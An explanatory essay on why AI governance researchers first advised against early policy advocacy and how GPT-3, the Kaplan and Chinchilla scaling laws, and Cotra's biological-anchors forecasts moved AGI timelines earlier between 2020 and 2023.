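# Shorter AGI timelines after GPT-3 and the case for urgent AI policy action, 2020 to 2023

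## Why did AI governance researchers advise against early policy advocacy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. A timeline is usually a probability distribution over dates, but people often give only the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Longtermist AI governance is work on AI policy and institutions that people do for its effects on the long-term future. They worry about outcomes such as human extinction, war between great powers and dictatorships that nobody could ever overthrow.

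Until about 2021, most people in the small field of AI governance thought it was too early to press governments for specific laws. By 2023, many of them were calling for immediate regulation. In between, they had come to expect AGI sooner, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and researchers worked out how predictably such models improve with scale. Only some of their reasons for opposing advocacy had depended on when AGI would arrive, so judging whether shorter timelines caused the shift requires looking at those reasons first.

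Much of the early thinking came from two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford where the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked. It housed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg (2024) recounts FHI's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. Both organisations had close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

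Open Philanthropy forecast the arrival of transformative AI rather than AGI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete tests. For example, AI would count if it could do unaided, for roughly what human workers cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It would also count if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology that then transformed the world. A system could meet one of these tests while lacking many human abilities, so transformative AI might arrive before AGI.

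### Flynn's argument

Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a career advice post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the plainest case for waiting. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He explained why most of the many able people who wanted to work on AI policy could not yet do much that was directly useful.

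Flynn first argued that a good strategy for advanced AI depended on large questions that nobody yet knew how to pose properly. These included whether one actor or many would end up with the most advanced systems, what sets off or dampens an arms race, and how open researchers should be with their results. Flynn called the work of untangling such questions "disentanglement research". He thought the talent for it was rare and hard to spot in advance, and admitted that he had tried it himself and failed. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example that researchers had no good taxonomy of the ways AI might develop, so they could not make statements of the form "policy X would help in scenarios A and B, but not in scenario C".

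Practical policy work depended on disentanglement, which would produce questions that ordinary researchers could study. Their answers would give a strategic direction, and concrete recommendations would follow. Only then would there be work for lobbyists, officials and campaigners. According to Flynn, progress in 2017 had stalled near the start of this sequence. He listed policy questions that he could not answer: whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, whether governments should spend more on AI research, how they should regulate autonomous weapons, and whether developers should face strict liability for accidents (paying for the harm whether or not they were at fault).

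Flynn gave two reasons not to act on best guesses, though people in politics do so all the time. First, he thought the usual rules of thumb were unreliable in this area. Thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that openness, competition law, government regulation and public attention to AI risk might all be bad, and that invasive surveillance, corporate concentration and weaker cyber security might be good. He stressed that these arguments were exploratory and that nobody held them firmly, and he found them very counter-intuitive. But a well-informed person who cannot rule them out does not know which policies to push for. Second, early choices tend to narrow later ones, which is known as path dependence. It is hard to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. He concluded that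 advocates should wait until the overall picture was clear and then push for whatever would do most good.

He made an exception for a few recommendations that looked good in almost any scenario. Governments could fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. Very tentatively, he also suggested joint research projects between governments, with open membership and sites in fairly neutral countries. Even this short list drew doubts from his reviewers. Miles Brundage warned that any detailed proposal was unlikely to prove robust, because arms races are probably bad but there are many imaginable ways to avoid one, and big new projects could leak information or politicise the subject. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute gave similarly broad advice in his evidence to the British Parliament in 2016. According to the institute's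 own summary, he asked governments to take a global view and not to assume that AI's capabilities have a clear upper limit.

Flynn advised most readers to prepare by doing well at university, going to graduate school, building up credentials and getting into positions of influence, above all in the US federal government, so that they could move quickly once a direction emerged. He warned that, depending on how slowly the research went and how soon advanced AI came, there might be only "a very narrow window of time" for a massive mobilisation. The post is now marked "No longer endorsed", with no date or explanation, so the label alone doesn't show that shorter timelines changed Flynn's mind.

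### How widely people shared the view

Flynn claimed "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely. This is one person's testimony rather than a survey, but he was well placed to give it. Twelve people commented on his drafts, including Brundage, Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Allan Dafoe, the political scientist behind GovAI's research agenda. Flynn cautioned that none of them should be assumed to endorse the text. His endnotes record several disagreements with reviewers, but none about whether the consensus existed.

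Open Philanthropy had said much the same a year earlier. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky judged that government regulation of AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He thought it would slow down systems that posed few risks and did significant good, and might drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people funded by Open Philanthropy to study the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to their subject, which could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then turn hostile to any discussion of the risks. He wanted to fund credible public analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts ended up arguing against it for the foreseeable future.

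Dafoe (2018) observed in *AI Governance* that leaders of governments and firms were already asking for policy guidance. He concluded that research was urgently needed, and he filled the agenda with questions for scholars. The field's output matched this focus on research, with GovAI (2018) reporting more than ten research outputs for the year, from academic papers to a report on the malicious use of AI.

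Some readers of Flynn's post accepted his description but disputed the advice. One commenter, who claimed an inside view of Washington, argued that other people would not wait. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, American think tanks were hiring, and if careful people stayed silent, legislators would act on less considered ideas. The commenter added that those who advise early tend to gain lasting influence, so path dependence can be a reason to speak up. The commenter also doubted that the uncertainty would ever shrink enough, and thought it better to make reversible mistakes early and learn from them when they would do less harm. Another reader suggested that for some policies the time left to intervene might be as short as one to five years.

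These objections show that waiting had drawbacks Flynn mostly leaves out of his post. They are weaker against his main point, because an advocate who is included in policy discussions still has to know what to ask for. On strict liability, for example, the commenters knew no better than Flynn what to ask for.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and it has since been called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but cannot then know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how manufacturers designed cars and how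 people used them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

Little is known about a new technology at first, partly because it keeps changing. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their lives and businesses around it. AI was still near the start of this process in 2017. In Karnofsky's view, the systems of the day posed few risks, so there was little experience of harm on which to base rules.

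The dilemma gives governments a reason to wait, because they do not yet know enough, and a reason to act early, because their control is shrinking. Flynn adds that laws also become hard to change. A government that waits may find the industry too entrenched to steer, but acting early may leave it stuck with a bad statute. Much then depends on whether the industry or the law becomes hard to change faster. Flynn offered general observations about politics on this question, but no evidence specific to AI.

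Collingridge looked for ways to make decisions under ignorance. Genus and Stirling list several, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment and preferring decisions that people can correct if they turn out badly. For example, it is easier to change course with a system of many small units than with a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Applied to AI policy, this would favour modest measures that a government can undo. Funding for safety research fits, since a government can cut a budget. The advice to hold back on nearly everything else is harder to reconcile with Collingridge, unless almost every other policy was hard to reverse. Flynn made the weaker claim that path dependencies develop quickly "in many areas".

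### Three reasons for waiting

The researchers who advised waiting had at least three reasons, which they tended to give together but which are worth considering separately.

One reason was that they did not know whether a given policy would help or harm. Flynn's list of unanswerable questions and Karnofsky's fear that regulation would backfire both reflect this uncertainty. The field later called this a lack of strategic clarity, meaning that researchers did not know which intermediate goals would improve later outcomes. Intermediate goals are policy aims, such as licensing large training runs, that people pursue for their expected effect on those outcomes. Muehlhauser was still writing about this lack of clarity in 2021.

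Another reason was the fear of locking in a bad policy. Not knowing a policy's effects is a reason to delay when the policy would be hard to reverse. If a legislature could pass a law, watch what happened and repeal it the next year, the same uncertainty would be a reason to experiment. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for what one gains by putting off a hard-to-reverse decision until more is known.

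The last reason was a belief that there was still time. If researchers need ten years to find out which laws would help, and AGI is forty years off, then staying silent for those ten years does little harm. Few people said this outright, and it would be unfair to say they simply assumed it. Flynn gave no date and warned of the narrow window. Dafoe wrote in the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, that solutions were needed by an "unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". He opened his research agenda with an imagined case in which a leading laboratory concludes, only a year from then, that a big push could bring superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. Karnofsky thought transformative AI "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", yet he treated even a 20-year horizon as urgent for a philanthropist, because philanthropy often takes that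 long to produce results. Still, the career advice implied that there was time, since it makes sense to tell someone to go to graduate school and then work up to a position of influence only if you expect the decisive years to come after that.

Of these reasons, only the belief that there was time depends directly on timelines. If Flynn had learned for certain in 2017 that AGI would arrive in five years, he would have known no more about whether strict liability was a good idea and had less time to find out. A bad statute would have been just as awkward to repeal. Shorter timelines don't help anyone identify bad laws, though they might well change how heavily a person weighs the risk of a bad law against the risk of having none.

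In May 2016, Cotton-Barratt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the average expert, across several surveys, saw a 50% chance of human-level AI in almost all domains by some year between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. Also before 2020, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Dafoe, drawing on AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, put the chance of AI better than all humans at all tasks at about 10% within a decade and 25% within two.

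## What did GPT-3, the scaling laws and Chinchilla show?

Forecasts made before 2020 came mostly from expert surveys and informed judgement. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Google's London AI laboratory, DeepMind, gave forecasters more concrete evidence by measuring how much language models improve when developers spend more on training them.

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. Loss measures the model's prediction error and is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token.

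### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) fitted such laws to models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each input, which means that each tenfold increase in that input cut the loss by the same percentage. For compute, a tenfold increase multiplied the loss by 10^-0.050, a cut of about 11%.

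| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 16% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | about 20% |
| Training compute, with a model of the best size | 0.050 | about 11% |

Each row holds only when nothing else is in short supply. A huge model trained on too little text stops improving, and so does a small model trained on unlimited text.

These are sharply diminishing returns. To halve the loss by adding compute, a developer needs about a million times as much. The curves impressed people because they were so regular. The trends ran over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending at the top, though Kaplan and colleagues accepted that they must eventually flatten. The design of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely changed the loss, so progress on this measure, at least, didn't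 seem to need a better design.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only about 1.8 times as much text. The model should grow more than the data even though, in the table, extra data cuts the loss faster than extra parameters. A recent review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. These results favored building very large models and stopping their training early, and OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3.

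The paper doesn't forecast AGI. Anyone using its laws to make such a forecast would also need to know how fast spending on compute will grow and how low the loss has to go before a model can do the work in question.

### GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, having trained it on about 300 billion tokens. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compared it with seven smaller versions and found that the loss continued to follow the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

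Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, the user could type in a handful of worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new case, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning.

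GPT-3's results were uneven. On LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% when given a few examples, compared with a previous best of 68.0%. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, it scored 71.2% without searching documents, ahead of a fine-tuned system that could search them and scored 68.0%. But on Natural Questions, which depends on fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia, GPT-3 scored only 29.9%. A fine-tuned model that also answered without searching documents scored 36.6%, and the system that could search them scored 44.5%. GPT-3 also did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two standard collections of language tasks, among those where it trailed specialised systems.

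Some of GPT-3's good scores warrant a little caution. OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug in the filter left some in, including a significant minority of those in the LAMBADA benchmark. Brown and colleagues checked and concluded that this had a negligible effect on the LAMBADA score.

The trend across model sizes mattered more for timelines than any single score. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the models had examples to learn from. Bigger models seemed better at picking up a task on the spot, which nobody had designed them to do. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to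 continue well beyond GPT-3's size.

### If size is enough, money sets the date

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) drew the boldest conclusion. In *The scaling hypothesis*, an essay dated 28 May 2020, he argued that intelligence might result from training simple networks at a large enough scale. On this view, once researchers have a design that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they make the network larger and give it more varied data. They would not have to invent reasoning or abstraction separately.

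GPT-3 was good evidence for this because it was so simple. OpenAI had kept almost the same design as GPT-2 and trained it only to predict text from the internet. Branwen himself had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not.

He then looked at the price. Training GPT-3 cost something like $5 million, and he thought a model with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million. That is a lot for a university department but little for a large company or a government. If scale was all that was missing, the main obstacle was that few organisations believed in it. As *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes them, DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, finding the right algorithm for each part, and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too practical to gamble on such a speculative idea. Branwen doubted that GPT-3 would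 set off an arms race. (He has gone on editing the essay, so some passages are later than May 2020.)

Andy Jones took the argument about money further that summer in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. He used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't realised it. When somebody does, the resulting system is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about the same on capital investment. A company of that size could easily put $1 billion into a model a hundred times larger. Jones considered possible obstacles, such as the supply of chips, the difficulty of linking hundreds of thousands of them and the amount of text in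 existence, and did not think any of them would clearly prevent it. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger, on timelines "measured in months".

This reasoning changes what a forecaster has to predict. If AGI needs several new ideas, there is no good way to estimate when people will have them. But if it mostly needs a bigger budget, the forecaster can look at what companies can afford, and a willing company can multiply its spending a hundredfold in a few years. Forecasters who accept this premise expect AGI sooner, and their remaining uncertainty is largely about how much a few executives will decide to spend.

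The executives took longer than Jones expected. About nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project with anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called his post "shrill", and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He still believed the money was there, but persuading people to spend it had proved much harder than he had thought. He added that he was the only person he knew of who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people who might be expected to do the same. This is only his impression, but it suggests that GPT-3 alone did not immediately lead many people to make such a change.

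In a later comment under the same post, Branwen judged that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved "enormously" towards scaling since May 2020. So the overhang argument was roughly right about what companies could afford to spend on scaling, but wrong about how soon they would want to.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Both arguments assume that a lower loss will bring the abilities that matter. The scaling laws don't establish this, because they predict the average error over all the tokens in a text, most of which are easy to guess.

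Branwen acknowledged this difficulty but argued that the last small reductions in loss might matter most. He imagined a model that picks "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name. Any reader would notice the mistakes, yet fixing them would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Early in training, a model greatly reduces its loss by learning spelling and common words. Near the end, it still has to learn cause and effect, logic and what people in a story intend, which account for only tiny fractions of the loss.

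But the same arithmetic makes the loss a poor guide to which abilities a model has. Two models could have nearly the same loss even though only one of them can follow an argument. Branwen estimated that a thousand times more compute would lower GPT-3's loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. In an imagined dialogue, he wrote that he didn't know what such a model would learn, and that he knew of nobody who did.

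He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3, but he seems to have mixed two units. The 3.3 is in bits, while the formula that gives 1.73 for GPT-3 appears to use nats, the larger unit in which Kaplan and colleagues report loss. GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 nats, so the drop was closer to a quarter. This probably helps his case, because a drop of a quarter had been enough to bring few-shot learning, and the next thousandfold increase was projected to bring another drop of similar size. But he was still extrapolating from only one earlier step.

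The sceptical LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that people would make wonderful things with larger models, but predicted that these models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The argument from GPT to AGI starts from the premise that the loss will keep falling, and the post objected that a lower loss need not bring new kinds of ability. Its prediction was much too pessimistic about the models that followed, but the objection was valid, and people who shortened their timelines in 2020 had to guess that a lower loss would bring those abilities.

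GPT-3's results contain some evidence for each side. On LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues found that presenting the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with examples lowered their smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by about 10%. A researcher who had tested only the small model would have thought the method useless. A new ability appeared with size, as Branwen's hypothesis predicts, but the smooth loss curve did not indicate that it would.

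### Chinchilla

By early 2022 several companies had built models larger than GPT-3, including DeepMind, whose Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Most had trained their models on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues argued in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that all these models were too big for the amount of text used to train them.

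The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, and they estimated the answer in three ways:

- They took a range of model sizes, trained each for four different lengths of time, and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
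- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size for that budget.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The optimal number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. Parameters and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles the size of the model should also double the amount of training text.

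Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model. If a long run is stopped early, its learning rate is still high, and its loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. These higher losses distorted the comparison between size and data. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that they left out embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When the study simulated small models from DeepMind's formula and counted parameters in the old way, it got an exponent close to 0.73. The original measurements were consistent with DeepMind's law but were a poor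 guide for large models.

DeepMind's formula for the loss is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with a perfect model, because no one can predict text with certainty. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for having finite data.

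To test the idea, the team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so the two models cost about the same to train. The formula gives:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
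| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's penalty for limited training data is nearly five times its penalty for limited size. Chinchilla's size penalty is a little higher than Gopher's, but its data penalty is lower by much more.

The difference in loss was only 0.05, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes, since DeepMind also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. Chinchilla was also trained on more text, which may have included more of the test material, a problem Hoffmann and colleagues warned about for some of the other benchmarks. The comparison also involved only two large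 models. Still, DeepMind made a prediction from small models and then confirmed it with an expensive large one, which is a fairly demanding test.

DeepMind's fitted formula needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and tried to repeat the fit. The published constants did not match the points. They also implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20 and DeepMind's other two methods also gave about 20. Margins of error as narrow as those DeepMind reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. Part of the problem was that the paper rounded its constants too coarsely. The DeepMind team also confirmed that its fitting software had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of summing them.

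Besiroglu and colleagues arrived at

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

which brings the recommended ratio back to about 20. With these constants Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97. The main finding survives, but the predicted gap between the two models is less than half as large as before.

### Did Chinchilla bring AGI closer?

Chinchilla seemed a reason to expect AGI sooner. DeepMind had trained a much better model with the same compute by dividing it differently between model size and training data, and anyone could now do the same. The new model also needed less compute to run. Its MMLU score in March 2022 was above the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023.

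The data requirement pointed the other way. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. GPT-3 had used 0.3 trillion. In 2020, Jones had said he would be surprised if data turned out to be the constraint. He thought a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, which the world's books could more or less supply. DeepMind's estimates imply about 33 trillion for the same compute.

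In July 2022 another LessWrong post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, argued that data had become the limit on language models. Under the published formula, a model with infinitely many parameters would have no penalty for size. But if it were trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, its loss would still be 1.69 + 0.251, or about 1.94, which is no better than Chinchilla's.

The corrected constants weaken this considerably. They give the infinitely large model a loss of about 1.95 and Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, so a big enough model could catch up after all, with roughly two trillion parameters. That would be very wasteful, and data still matters more than people thought in 2020, but part of the alarm about data came from a badly fitted curve.

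Chinchilla also affected forecasts based on the human brain, such as Ajeya Cotra's at Open Philanthropy in 2020. These estimate the compute needed to train a model of roughly the brain's size. A model ten times larger needs about 23 times the compute under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling rule, but 100 times under DeepMind's, because the data must grow tenfold as well. The finding therefore implies a later date for someone who thinks AGI requires a model of some fixed, very large size.

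These readings conflict because they hold different things fixed. Chinchilla reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance but increased the compute needed to train a model with a given number of parameters. The experiments did not test which of these AGI depends on. I would give more weight to performance, since Chinchilla showed that a smaller model can beat one four times its size, but forecasters who relied on the brain had few alternatives to starting from parameter count.

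Two other results from that spring added to the impression of speed. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was a single network that used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind had trained it on 604 tasks, so its range is weaker evidence of general ability than GPT-3's success at tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. But Gato showed that the approach behind language models could extend to images and robots. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen took Gato, Chinchilla and PaLM as a sign that scaling was continuing and that performance was still improving along the earlier trend.

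### Scaling since 2022

Researchers still use DeepMind's methods but argue about the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the model sizes in the original paper did not match the standard way of counting parameters. It repeated the analysis with three different counts, and the key results held each time. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found systematic biases in the method that estimates which model size gives the lowest loss for each compute budget. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examined the difficulties of estimating the formula, which is still widely used.

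These details matter most when extrapolating far beyond the models measured, as forecasters of AGI must. *Skaling* (2026) compared DeepMind's formula with a newer one that combines it with features of the older law. In one test of distant extrapolation, the newer formula cut the error from 9.82 to 1.57. In another, with a fuller set of data, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.46 and 2.32. A formula that fits existing models very well can still predict poorly far beyond them, depending on which models the researchers happened to train.

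The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also applies more narrowly than many people assumed. Hoffmann and colleagues sought the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, so the ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would talk casually about models a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as much data, with video and images as well as text. He answered "Roughly, yes" in a note he added to the essay in October 2025.

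## How far did forecasts of AGI move between 2020 and 2023?

Nearly all the forecasters who revised their published dates for AGI between 2020 and 2023 moved them earlier, some by about five years and others by more than twenty-five. The shifts varied partly because forecasters used different milestones as stand-ins for AGI. These included a machine that passes four specified tests and one that speeds up economic growth tenfold, which is much harder to build.

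### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posted the most detailed forecast of the period, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on LessWrong in September 2020. She forecast when transformative AI would arrive, which she defined in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, would then double every two and a half.

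Cotra assumed that compute was the main thing holding AI back, and asked when a developer could afford enough of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* is a useful guide to her method, which has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs each second.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model comparable to the brain.
3. Project when somebody will be able and willing to pay for that much compute.

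The second step is the hardest, because "training" a brain could mean one person's childhood or the whole of evolution. Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. She reserved the remaining 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six were much too low.

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
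| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that needs 1 to 1,000 seconds of data per lesson | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with 1,000 to a million seconds per lesson | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with a million to a billion seconds per lesson | 10^37 | 20% |
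| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra gave the most weight to the three neural network anchors. For these, she assumed a model that does about as much computation as the brain while processing the same amount of data, and used scaling laws to estimate how many data points a model of that size needs. She also had to decide how long each data point is. She called this the "effective horizon length", meaning the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a change improved it. About a second's worth is enough for guessing the next word, but a skill like running a research project might take months' worth, and training would then require far more computation. Cotra allowed for anything from one second to a billion seconds, about 32 years, and named this as her largest source of uncertainty.

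Google trained PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the short-horizon anchor requires 40 million times as much.

For the last step, Cotra extrapolated three trends. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. From 2025, developers would double their spending on the largest training run every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

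A rough calculation turns these trends into a date. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times what the world produces in a year. By 2050 the price of compute would have halved twelve times. If algorithms also doubled in efficiency every two and a half years, the two trends together would cut the cost by a factor of about 17 million, to $18 billion, which a large company or a government could pay. (This ignores the limits Cotra set on how far algorithms could improve.) The short-horizon anchor reaches a similar price around 2040 and the long-horizon anchor around 2060, so uncertainty about which anchor is right is enough to make the date uncertain by decades.

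When Cotra combined all the anchors, the model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She thought these probabilities were too high for early dates, because the model left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for later ones, because researchers would have time to find other routes. Her own estimate was about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She warned readers that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked them not to share the main charts without the rest of the report.

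People could get very different dates from the same framework. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, recalled years later that he had changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and got a median of around 2030. A critic replied that if the method could produce either 2030 or 2050, its users should admit that the intuition came first. I think this is a fair criticism of the final date, but the spreadsheet did let two people whose forecasts were twenty years apart find the assumptions they disagreed on.

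### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave much earlier dates. In August 2022 she put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Two years before, she had given 15% by 2036. She calculated that raising this to 35% was justified only if what she had seen and thought of since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't.

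She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first few have little to do with new models.

The most important change was that she required less of a transformative model. In 2020 she had imagined that it would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough. If the field needed ten more years of work to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up that work tenfold would cut the time to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough.

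This also affected her view of the horizon length. She had expected a transformative model to need the ability to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which seemed to require long and expensive training. She saw no sign in those two years that such training had become cheaper, but she came to think that the first transformative systems could do without it, because a model that writes code can practise on short tasks with plentiful data. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor with lower training costs, in which developers train something like a language model roughly the size of the brain.

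She also decided that she had projected hardware and algorithm trends too mechanically. If AI products made money before AI became transformative, investors would put more into research, and progress would speed up.

She turned to what had happened since 2020 only after these. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, and she was unsure how much weight to give that. Chinchilla pushed her model slightly towards later dates (see the previous section).

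Finally, a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much useful compute as she had assumed. On her own trends, a tenfold correction makes the forecast two to four years earlier. A substantial part of the ten-year shift therefore came from checking hardware prices more carefully.

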